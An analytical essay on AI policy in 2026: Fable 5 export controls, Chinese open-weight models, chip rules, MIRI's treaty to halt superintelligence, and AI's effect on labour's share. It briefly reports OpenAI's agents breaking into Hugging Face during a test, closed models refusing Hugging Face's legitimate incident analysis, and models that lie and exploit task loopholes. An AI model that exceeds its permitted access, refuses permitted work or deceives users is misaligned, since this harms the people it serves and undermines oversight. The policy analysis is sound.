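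On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. It had also agreed to look for security problems and fix them, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic separately promised the government expanded early access to new models and computing time for its own tests. Some outlets credited the reversal to industry complaints and fear of foreign competition, but The Next Web treats this as analysis rather than an official explanation.

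No court ruled on whether the order was legal, so Commerce can claim the same power again. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Under an executive order of 2 June, developers may show the government their new models up to 30 days before release. This scheme is voluntary mainly in name, because Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow this path.

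Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Private letters to single companies provide neither a statutory process nor a technical basis, and they leave a future administration free to favour some developers over others.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

Commerce could stop Fable because Anthropic ran it, but it could not have done the same with Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026 and published as open weights eleven days later. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable US models. Before Moonshot released the weights, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the company of covertly distilling US models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott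 Bessent said that sanctions and blacklisting were possible (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

The accusation that Moonshot copied Fable 5 looks weak. Fable was on public sale for three days in June and then only from 1 July, about two weeks before Kimi K3 came out. The researcher Nathan Lambert concluded from this timeline that Fable probably had no impact on Kimi K3. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, a competitor of Moonshot, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. Moonshot denies distilling the model from others. The wider complaint about distillation has better support. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

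*Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (Just Security, 2026) lists several responses that US officials have floated. The president could declare a national emergency and restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models. Officials could keep the models out of government systems, have intelligence agencies and financial regulators send warning letters, require companies to disclose which models they use, or pressure companies informally through hostile hearings in Congress. Some officials proposed export controls, which the article describes as puzzling because US companies would be importing the models.

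The most serious option was the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's export blacklist. Adding a Chinese developer to it would have effectively barred US companies from using its models without a licence, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). An interagency panel had already approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan reported in June in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

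Much of the industry opposed restrictions. An open letter defending open weights had 77 signatories on 24 July, according to PPC Land (2026), and later had 179. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined after that. In the text published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories accepted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but opposed prohibition, partly because defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too.

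Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army.

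In Anthropic (2026), Amodei also asked the United States to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

Just Security reads this as an indirect way of eliminating Anthropic's main open competitors. On this reading, the government would accept open models from American and European developers but use unproven claims of distillation to ban Chinese ones. That goes beyond what Amodei wrote, since he explicitly rejected a ban as the remedy. But he left the alternative vague, and an official who wanted to blacklist Moonshot could easily cite his complaint about distillation. Just Security would prefer to allow any model onto the US market if it passes tests for cyber,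 biological and loss-of-control risks, whatever its country of origin. China already requires public AI services to pass a government review, mainly of their political content.

By mid-October the US administration had not blacklisted any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou describes a mix of procurement bans, technical defences by US companies and support for American open models. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning for training.

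### China's draft export controls

The Chinese government may do more than Washington to limit the supply of Chinese open models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. Developers would need a licence to export the weights, source code and other core technology of a large model that met any one of three thresholds, as ChinaTalk (2026) explains:

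- training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- the model has at least two trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- the model ranks in the global top ten for overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, safety, training efficiency or a similar measure.

Accounts differ on whether the rule depends on a model's training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the size and ranking tests as applying to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. If that condition applies throughout, the rule covers fewer models than the thresholds alone would.

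No released Chinese model has yet reached the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest training run used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the limit. Four models exceed the size threshold, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The results differ so much because many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights but, as its name indicates, uses about 95 billion at a time. At six operations per active weight, training takes about 5.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the model would reach the compute threshold only after about 175 trillion tokens. The largest Chinese compute budget to date would be enough to train it on about 35 trillion.

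Developers could stay under the size limit by building slightly smaller models. The ranking test would be harder to avoid, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking body and a place in the top ten on a single measure might be enough. It could cover a mediocre model that many people use. A test this broad gives officials wide discretion over which models to control.

One part of the plan took effect at once. Chinese companies must register exports of any of the 40 technologies beforehand, and must also register exports already under way. A company must register when it sells or licenses the technology abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. Posting weights on a public website involves no buyer or contract, so a developer may have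 to judge for itself whether it needs to register.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, including published weights, so people who have downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the proposal would also not restrict foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. But a company that put a covered model on servers abroad would be exporting it. China would control transfers of a model but leave remote use unrestricted, the opposite of Commerce's approach to Fable.

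The ministry promises to clear future open models as soon as developers file. If it keeps this promise, developers would have some paperwork and the public would lose little. But Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told the South China Morning Post that it was unclear what the promise would mean in practice. Officials who receive a filing before each release can also start refusing some releases later, without a new law. Because the rule exempts public weights, developers have a reason to publish large models before it becomes final.

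The consultation closed on 15 November. No final rule has been confirmed as of early December, so the interim registration is presumably still in force.

### The US rule on rented chips

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in other countries. In mid-November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close this loophole. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that data centres abroad serving companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil face extra licensing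 requirements. ABC News reported on 16 November that the rule had taken effect immediately, while VOA gives the date as 19 November.

Some operators that already rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies need permission to continue after 17 February 2027. BIS will decide case by case, so a complete cut-off is possible but not certain.

The rule concerns chips rather than open weights, but it affects the Chinese companies behind the strongest open models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that losing all of this computing could lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but fell behind schedule, and a source told Reuters that the new rule could push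 the release into 2027.

Longer gaps between releases would increase the open-weight lag. If a developer releases a model every six months, its newest model is three months old on average. If it releases one every year, the average age is six months. The lag therefore grows by three months on average, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as before. A developer with less compute would probably also build weaker models, which would increase the lag further. Other open developers could make up some of the difference if they did not depend on the same data centres.

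Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects crackdowns on distillation to have an effect sooner, mainly on updates to existing models, because developers use other models' answers in the later stages of training. Rented chips matter more for the long initial training runs for a new flagship model. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese company Huawei to train on its chips instead. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long runs at close to Western performance. If they can, the US rule will have delayed Chinese open models and given their developers a strong reason to stop buying American chips.

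### What a ban on open weights could reach

If the US government banned a Chinese open-weight model outright, it could order Hugging Face to remove the files, forbid Amazon, Microsoft and Google from offering the model on their clouds, and require businesses to stop using it. Large companies would mostly comply, since they have lawyers and auditors and could lose government contracts.

A ban would be most effective against the largest models. Even at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, and a leading AI chip has only a few hundred gigabytes of memory. Running the model takes a server with several such chips, which most people would have to rent. Banning cloud companies from hosting Kimi K3 would keep most Americans from running it unless they were willing to rent a server abroad. It would do little to stop people from running a small model on a laptop.

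A ban could not recall copies people have already downloaded. Users can share them privately, and sites in other countries can keep hosting them. People can also retrain and rename a model, which would make it hard for investigators to trace. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A ban could therefore keep future models from the public much more easily than current ones.

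Bans most easily stop the people who are least dangerous. Amodei makes this argument against a ban on business use, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate US companies. The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how such a ban could backfire. Hugging Face needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the closed models it tried refused because its requests looked like hacking. It ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Uren. A ban on Chinese models would have denied a law-abiding Hugging Face that option without hindering the attackers.

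### Would the rules protect the incumbents?

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to regulate, often through rules that burden their competitors more. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say that scrutiny of open weights could lead to regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Both companies sell closed models and face price pressure from cheaper Chinese models, so they have a clear motive to support such scrutiny.

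The evidence about their lobbying is mixed. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, the New York Times reported that both companies were privately pressing the government to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter defending them. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months, but the source is anonymous and "allies" is vague. In public, OpenAI says that Chinese progress is no argument against openness and calls for a national framework to test new models quickly.

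Anthropic and OpenAI do not always want the same rules. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A company might well prefer the stricter bill because it wanted to burden its rivals or because it took the risks seriously. Anthropic's call for chip controls could also have either motive, and the controls would slow its Chinese competitors in both cases.

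Supporters of openness also have money at stake. Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their clouds, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Many signatories would also like to weaken OpenAI and Anthropic. Their commercial interests don't make their arguments wrong, but the dispute is partly between two groups of large companies, one of which has the support of researchers and small businesses.

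If OpenAI and Anthropic have captured US policy, they have gained little from it so far. The government did not ban Chinese open models in the months after the July dispute, and it imposed two of its harshest measures of the year on Anthropic. The chip rule matches one of Anthropic's requests, but it also extends a long-standing US policy towards China and probably reduces sales at Nvidia, the richest incumbent.

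Rules that treat open and closed models identically on paper may be the greater danger. Commerce let Fable return after Anthropic added a classifier on its own servers and agreed to report malicious activity. A developer that has published its weights can do neither for copies that other people run. If a future testing law required developers to repair safeguards after release or monitor every user, it would close the market to open-weight models without mentioning them. A law that required only tests before release would not have this effect, particularly if it exempted weaker models built by startups and universities, as some of the industry proposals Amodei supports would.

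## Would a general ban on advanced AI prevent concentration or cause it?

A general ban could prevent concentration or cause it, depending mainly on whether it binds governments. If nobody may build more powerful AI, nobody can use it to dominate everyone else. But a ban that applies only to the public would leave the most powerful technology to the state and the firms it licenses. The leading proposals would bind everyone, but enforcing them would require the power to find every large cluster of chips on Earth, and that power would also be useful to a dictatorship.

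### Whom a ban binds

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that a physicist in the 1930s had found a way to make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The US government might then have banned nuclear physics outside its own high-security facilities. Bostrom expects such a ban to fail, because dismissed physicists would guess the secret, government employees would leak it and foreign scientists would find it independently. Until it failed, the ban would leave only the government able to build the bomb.

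Licensing could have much the same effect as an outright ban. Jeremy Howard of Fast.ai argued this in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards and licences for frontier models. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless, any more than they can for a computer, so he expected regulators to let the public use only a filtered service. Employees of the licensed companies would still have the full model and could retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next one. Everyone who wanted power would try to join them or steal a copy.

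Howard would rather regulate how people use AI and leave its development unregulated, because a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it. That argument became harder to accept in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. A rule on use could cover tests, since a test is a kind of use, but a rule that covered only products on sale would have missed this one.

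### The case for a halt

The best-known case for stopping everyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). ASI means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that building it with "anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. If they are right, exempting the army or a trusted company would defeat the purpose of a ban.

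MIRI began with technical safety research and turned towards policy in 2023, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Its Technical Governance Team has since drafted a treaty, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain the reasoning behind it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Developers don't write an AI's goals into it, and nobody can edit the weights by hand after training to give it a particular goal. Current models still lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, though their developers try to stop them. A far more capable system with the wrong goals might kill people to keep them from building a rival, or as a side effect of its other activities, and humanity would get no second chance to correct the mistake.

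Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, so governments need not accept all of this to support one. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents put the chance lower.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 has much wider support but is much less detailed. It asks governments to ban superintelligence development until most scientists agree it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, as a signatory.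 In a poll quoted in the comments on plex (2025), *Statement on Superintelligence*, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

Some signatories may want a ban partly to prevent concentration. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists economic disempowerment, lost civil liberties and extinction among the dangers. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes the Statement as a call for a global ban, unlike the 2023 letter, which requested a temporary pause. But the Statement doesn't say who would enforce the ban or decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

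### How the draft treaty would work

MIRI's draft does answer the question of enforcement. The United States and China would sign first and form an Executive Council that decides unanimously, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). A Coalition Technical Body would work under the council, inspecting data centres and updating the limits on training. The draft sets these limits in FLOP:

- Below 10²², developers need no permission.
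- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they must report their code, data and expected compute, and both US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run. The technical body can pause it.
- Above 10²⁴, the draft forbids training altogether. It also forbids post-training, which is further training of an existing model, above 10²³.

Current training runs far exceed these limits. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the maximum. GPT-5 took about 66 times the maximum, if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is right.

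Verification starts with hardware, because inspectors can find chips more easily than software. Governments would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. Anyone with chips whose combined computing power exceeds that of 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move them to a monitored facility. New chips are easier to track, because TSMC makes most of them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The technical body could monitor the few factories involved.

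Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing. Running an existing model would remain legal, but a large training run would not. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to tell the two apart. Large training runs depend on fast connections between chips, so the technical body could also limit connection speeds. A facility that could not prove what its chips were doing would have to close. Any signatory could request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site. Penalties would start with sanctions, with cyber or military attacks on the facility as a last resort.

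The 16-chip limit fits the ban on training fairly well. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach the forbidden level:

*10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds*

But better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 1.2 × 10²², and the same sixteen chips could train it in about three weeks. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training over many sites. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they prefer it to monitoring home computers, which might otherwise become necessary. Governments would check compliance by interviewing AI researchers and protecting whistleblowers.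 Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium before the book appeared. MIRI's version has advanced mainly on paper. A conference version, Scher and colleagues (2026), appeared in July and repeats that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's website, calls the draft a starting point and admits that MIRI "possibly made some foolish mistakes". MIRI now suggests reaching an agreement in stages, beginning with a joint US–Chinese promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure.

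### Who would hold power during a halt

A halt would preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. Owners could keep running the models they had already trained, but a newcomer would have to match GPT-5 with one sixty-sixth of the compute and no new algorithms. In MIRI's summary, none of the fifteen articles requires owners to share their older models. The public would keep the open-weight models it already had, but these would stop catching up with closed ones. Negotiators could add a sharing requirement, though many supporters of a halt would probably object to spreading the most dangerous models further.

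The treaty would also give two governments a veto over AI development everywhere. Each could block the other from seizing control of the technical body, but the veto does little to protect against both governments finding it convenient to agree. The technical body could authorise specialised training runs, for instance for medicine or safety research, and test new models with the details kept secret by default. If officials widened these exceptions far enough, the ban would in effect apply only to the public.

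A secret AI project would gain a greater advantage during a halt than it would now, because its rivals would have stopped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want to enforce the halt against countries outside the treaty too. Abecassis, one of Scher's colleagues, presents the signatories as a defensive military coalition.

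Moving chips into monitored sites makes secret training harder, but it also leaves large clusters on some state's territory. If a government expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could repeat a training run of GPT-5's size in about nineteen days. Other countries would know at once, but they would have less than three weeks to decide whether to attack. GPT-5 is not superintelligent, so a dangerous run would presumably take longer. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the delay to a decade or more, but their plan keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

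### The surveillance objection

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks that uniting the world against a danger may be worse than the danger. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), he argues that the Soviet and Maoist dictatorships were very secure even while millions starved. They softened after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors could see that people in freer countries lived better. Under a world government, there would be no freer country to compare with.

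Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He raised this to 25% if the number of independent countries fell to one and lowered it to 0.1% if the number did not fall. He feared that "overblown doomsday worries" would provide the excuse for unification. Caplan acknowledges that these numbers are guesswork, and 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower than 5%.

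Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. He also pointed out that a country with a breakthrough in AI could subjugate the others without asking them to unite. Caplan answered that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do this. So far followers have caught up with AI leaders within months, which supports Caplan. That could change if AI began to speed up the leader's research.

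MIRI's draft is far from a world government. Signatories keep their own governments and can withdraw with twelve months' notice, although during that time they must cooperate with measures to keep them from building ASI. Caplan would probably worry more about what the arrangement might lead to. He expected that a world environmental agency strong enough to achieve its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An agency that controlled the chips in an economy full of AI could gain similar power.

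Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse chip monitoring and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the current path is far more dangerous. Without a halt, they expect a private company to build ASI, perhaps with government help, and leave between one and ten people in control of it. Their argument is good if ASI is near and its first owner could keep a monopoly. Someone who expects neither would be accepting new police powers to prevent a dictatorship they think is unlikely.

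The easier a banned technology is to make, the more intrusive the policing must be. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at policing and at cooperation between states. If anyone could make a devastating bomb at home, police would have to stop every attempt in advance. Bostrom imagines doing this by having everyone wear a camera and microphone round the neck, at a cost of about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. He warns that, among other dangers, despots could use the system to prevent rebellion.

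Critics reply that a state with that much surveillance could stay rich and powerful even if it didn't prevent disasters. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that people misread Bostrom, and that he calls mass surveillance necessary only in a narrow case, such as a germ that one person could use to kill billions. The commenter is right that Bostrom doesn't explicitly recommend anything. He leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true and whether the remedy would be worth it. But he does say that general protection against easy mass destruction would require watching everyone in real time, which is a broader claim than the commenter describes.

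AI training does not yet require that, because inspectors can watch data centres instead of people. Howard doubted in 2023 that this would be enough. Gaming computers contain chips that can train AI, and he expected volunteers to link them over the internet, as they had for the scientific project Folding@home. If 10,000 gamers joined, each with a chip a tenth as fast as an H100, and slow connections wasted nine-tenths of the chips' combined speed, they would reach MIRI's forbidden level in under ten months. That supports Howard's doubt about the threshold. But training a model of GPT-5's size would take them about fifty years, and a project with 10,000 members would be hard to hide.

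Frontier AI has since moved further out of reach of home computers. *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that AI systems are getting bigger and running in ever larger data centres. This makes a ban on frontier training easier to enforce than Howard thought. It is also much of the reason so few companies can reach the frontier.

### What a halt would cost

Under MIRI's draft, people could keep using current models, and developers could keep working on narrow systems for uses such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. People would lose whatever later general models could have done. Scher and colleagues accept that loss, along with costs to industry and financial markets and the end of the US lead.

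By a rough calculation, how long a delay is justified depends heavily on the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. A halt that removed a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people would save 800 million lives on average, enough to justify about 130 years of delay. If it removed a risk of only 0.1%, it would justify sixteen months. MIRI thinks a halt might have to last decades. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would favour a longer halt, and Caplan's totalitarian risk, which would favour a shorter one. It also assumes that the halt removes the danger instead of postponing it.

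### What happened to other restricted technologies

Regulation did not eliminate civil nuclear power, the usual example cited by opponents of AI rules, who often warn that governments could regulate AI out of existence. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% in 2024, mainly because total demand grew while nuclear output stayed roughly level. Stricter safety rules raised costs, though cheap gas and badly managed construction also hurt the industry. The two newest US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, came about seven years late and cost over $30 billion. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023. Much of the construction moved abroad, and China now runs more than fifty reactors and is building more than any other country.

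Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no private group is known to. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which MIRI modelled its first article, let five countries keep their weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. MIRI's research limits also draw on the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the start. That ban applied only to the public, and the government went on building the weapons.

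Human cloning comes closest to a technology that stopped. Since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, about 70 countries have banned cloning to produce a baby. Nobody has confirmed a birth, even though the United States has no federal ban and the United Nations declaration of 2005 is not binding. It helped that few people want a cloned child, most scientists oppose the idea, and the procedure usually fails. Dolly was the one success in 277 attempts, and Chinese researchers who cloned monkeys in 2018 implanted 79 embryos to get two live births. Research on cloned human embryos continued where the law allowed it, and a team in Oregon produced stem cells from them in 2013.

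The US attempt to restrict encryption failed. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export only products with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. A graduate student broke one in three and a half hours in 1997. The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting the government obtain the keys, but hardly anyone bought it. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had released PGP, a free encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Some development had moved abroad, and in 2000 the government dropped most of the controls.

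A treaty could probably hold back new frontier training for some years because, like uranium enrichment, it takes scarce equipment and large sites that inspectors can find. It probably couldn't hold back open models already in circulation, which are more like PGP. The main difference from cloning is that governments want advanced AI for themselves, and they would also write the exemptions.

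## How could a few owners take most of the economic value of AI?

A few owners could take most of the value of AI even if no government banned it and everyone could use the best models. For that to happen, income would have to move from workers to the owners of capital (machines, software, buildings and everything else productive besides labour), and a small group would have to own most of that capital. Either change can happen without the other. If AI did nearly all the work but every household held an equal stake in it, nearly all income would go to owners, but incomes would be equal. Conversely, *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that two firms grow 60 to 80% of America's carrots. Carrots bring in too little money for this to make the country much more unequal.

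### When more capital raises the owners' share

Economists often describe an economy with a constant-elasticity production function, which relates output *Y* to capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Yʳ = aKʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ, where r = 1 − 1/σ*

The weight *a* measures how heavily production relies on capital. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace workers with machines. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital, firms use σ% more capital per worker.

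In a competitive market, each unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which is *a(Y/K)¹⁻ʳ*. Multiplying this by *K* and dividing by *Y* gives the capital share. If *k* is capital per worker, the result is:

*capital share = akʳ ÷ (akʳ + 1 − a)*

Suppose *a* is 0.4 and capital per worker grows from 1 to 100. If σ is 2, then *r* is 0.5 and *kʳ* is 10, so the capital share is 4 ÷ 4.6, or about 87%. If σ is 0.5, then *r* is −1 and *kʳ* is 0.01, so the capital share is 0.004 ÷ 0.604, or under 1%.

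| | Capital share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (*k* = 1) | 40% | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| *k* = 100, σ = 0.5 | 0.7% | 1.66 | 1.64 |
| *k* = 100, σ = 1 | 40% | 6.31 | 3.79 |
| *k* = 100, σ = 2 | 87% | 21.16 | 2.76 |

When the elasticity is low, the shortage of workers limits output. A worker can use only so many hammers, so extra capital soon adds almost nothing, and its owners have to compete for workers to use it. At σ = 0.5, even infinite capital would raise output per worker only to 1.67. At σ = 2, machines can keep adding to output without more workers, and their owners collect most of the gain.

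Past economies look more like the low-elasticity case. Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcaster, cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that US firms cannot easily substitute capital for labour. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%, even though capital has grown enormously. This is why Trammell and Patel reject the French economist Thomas Piketty's claim that accumulating capital has always tended to widen inequality. They think he will be right once AI and robots can replace workers.

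For a few owners to take most of the economic value of AI, an extra machine must be useful without an extra worker. Output still depends on people if robots need supervisors or data centres need technicians. If AI became very productive but still needed people for some important services, demand for those people would soar and labour's share of income could even rise. The economist Brian Albrecht notes that "robots building robots" can also mean that machines become cheaper to make or can mine their own materials (Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*). Either change would help capital accumulate without making machines better substitutes for workers such as nurses.

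### Automation and wages

Wages rise in all three cases in the table because the example only adds capital. Automation also lets machines do work that only people could do before, which raises the weight *a*. If capital per worker stays at 1 and *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.7, output doesn't change, but the wage falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With an elasticity of 2, capital per worker would then have to grow almost sixfold to bring the wage back to 0.6. The worry that machinery will hurt workers is two centuries old. The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that it would not, but he had changed his mind by 1821 (Krugman 2026, *Technology, Capital and Skills*).

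In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who discloses that he is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, examines the end point of automation. He assumes that computers can do any work if they have enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Some work, likely including food and energy production, is a bottleneck, meaning that growth would stall without more of it. Other work, such as hospitality or literature, is supplementary, meaning that people value it but the economy can grow without more of it. As compute accumulates, computers take on all the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it alongside them. People may also keep some supplementary work to themselves.

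From then on, the contributions of people and computers simply add up. If computers also do some of every kind of supplementary work, the formula is:

*output = A × (compute + compute needed to replace all workers)*

Here *A* is the output from one unit of compute. A worker's labor is worth as much as the compute needed to replace it. If renting enough compute to do an accountant's hardest task costs $30 an hour, no employer will pay an accountant more than $30 an hour. Her wage stops growing with the economy, but it does not fall to zero, because compute always has other uses. People doing supplementary work that has not been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise employers would automate the work.

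According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that most human work won't be automated, because it isn't important enough. In his paper, he says only that much of today's work "may never be automated". In any case, keeping their jobs would not protect workers' share of income.

Restrepo explains why the principle of comparative advantage would not reserve essential jobs for people. Economists often cite this principle in response to fears about automation. Under it, two countries both gain when each concentrates on what it does relatively well, even if one is better at making everything. But if computers did half of the essential work and people did the other half, the computers' half would keep growing while the human half stayed the same size. The human half would hold back growth until computers took on some of it too.

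In Restrepo's model, labour's share of output can't exceed human brains' share of the total computing power of brains and computers. He cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, that the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹, and that the long-run limit may be around 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would perform between 8 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁷. To push labour's share below 1%, computer capacity would have to grow between about 8 million and 800 million times. It grew a thousandfold between 2007 and 2023, and at that pace the increase would take roughly four or five decades. Labour's share could fall that low much sooner if AI can do a job with far less computing than a brain uses, as a calculator already does for arithmetic.

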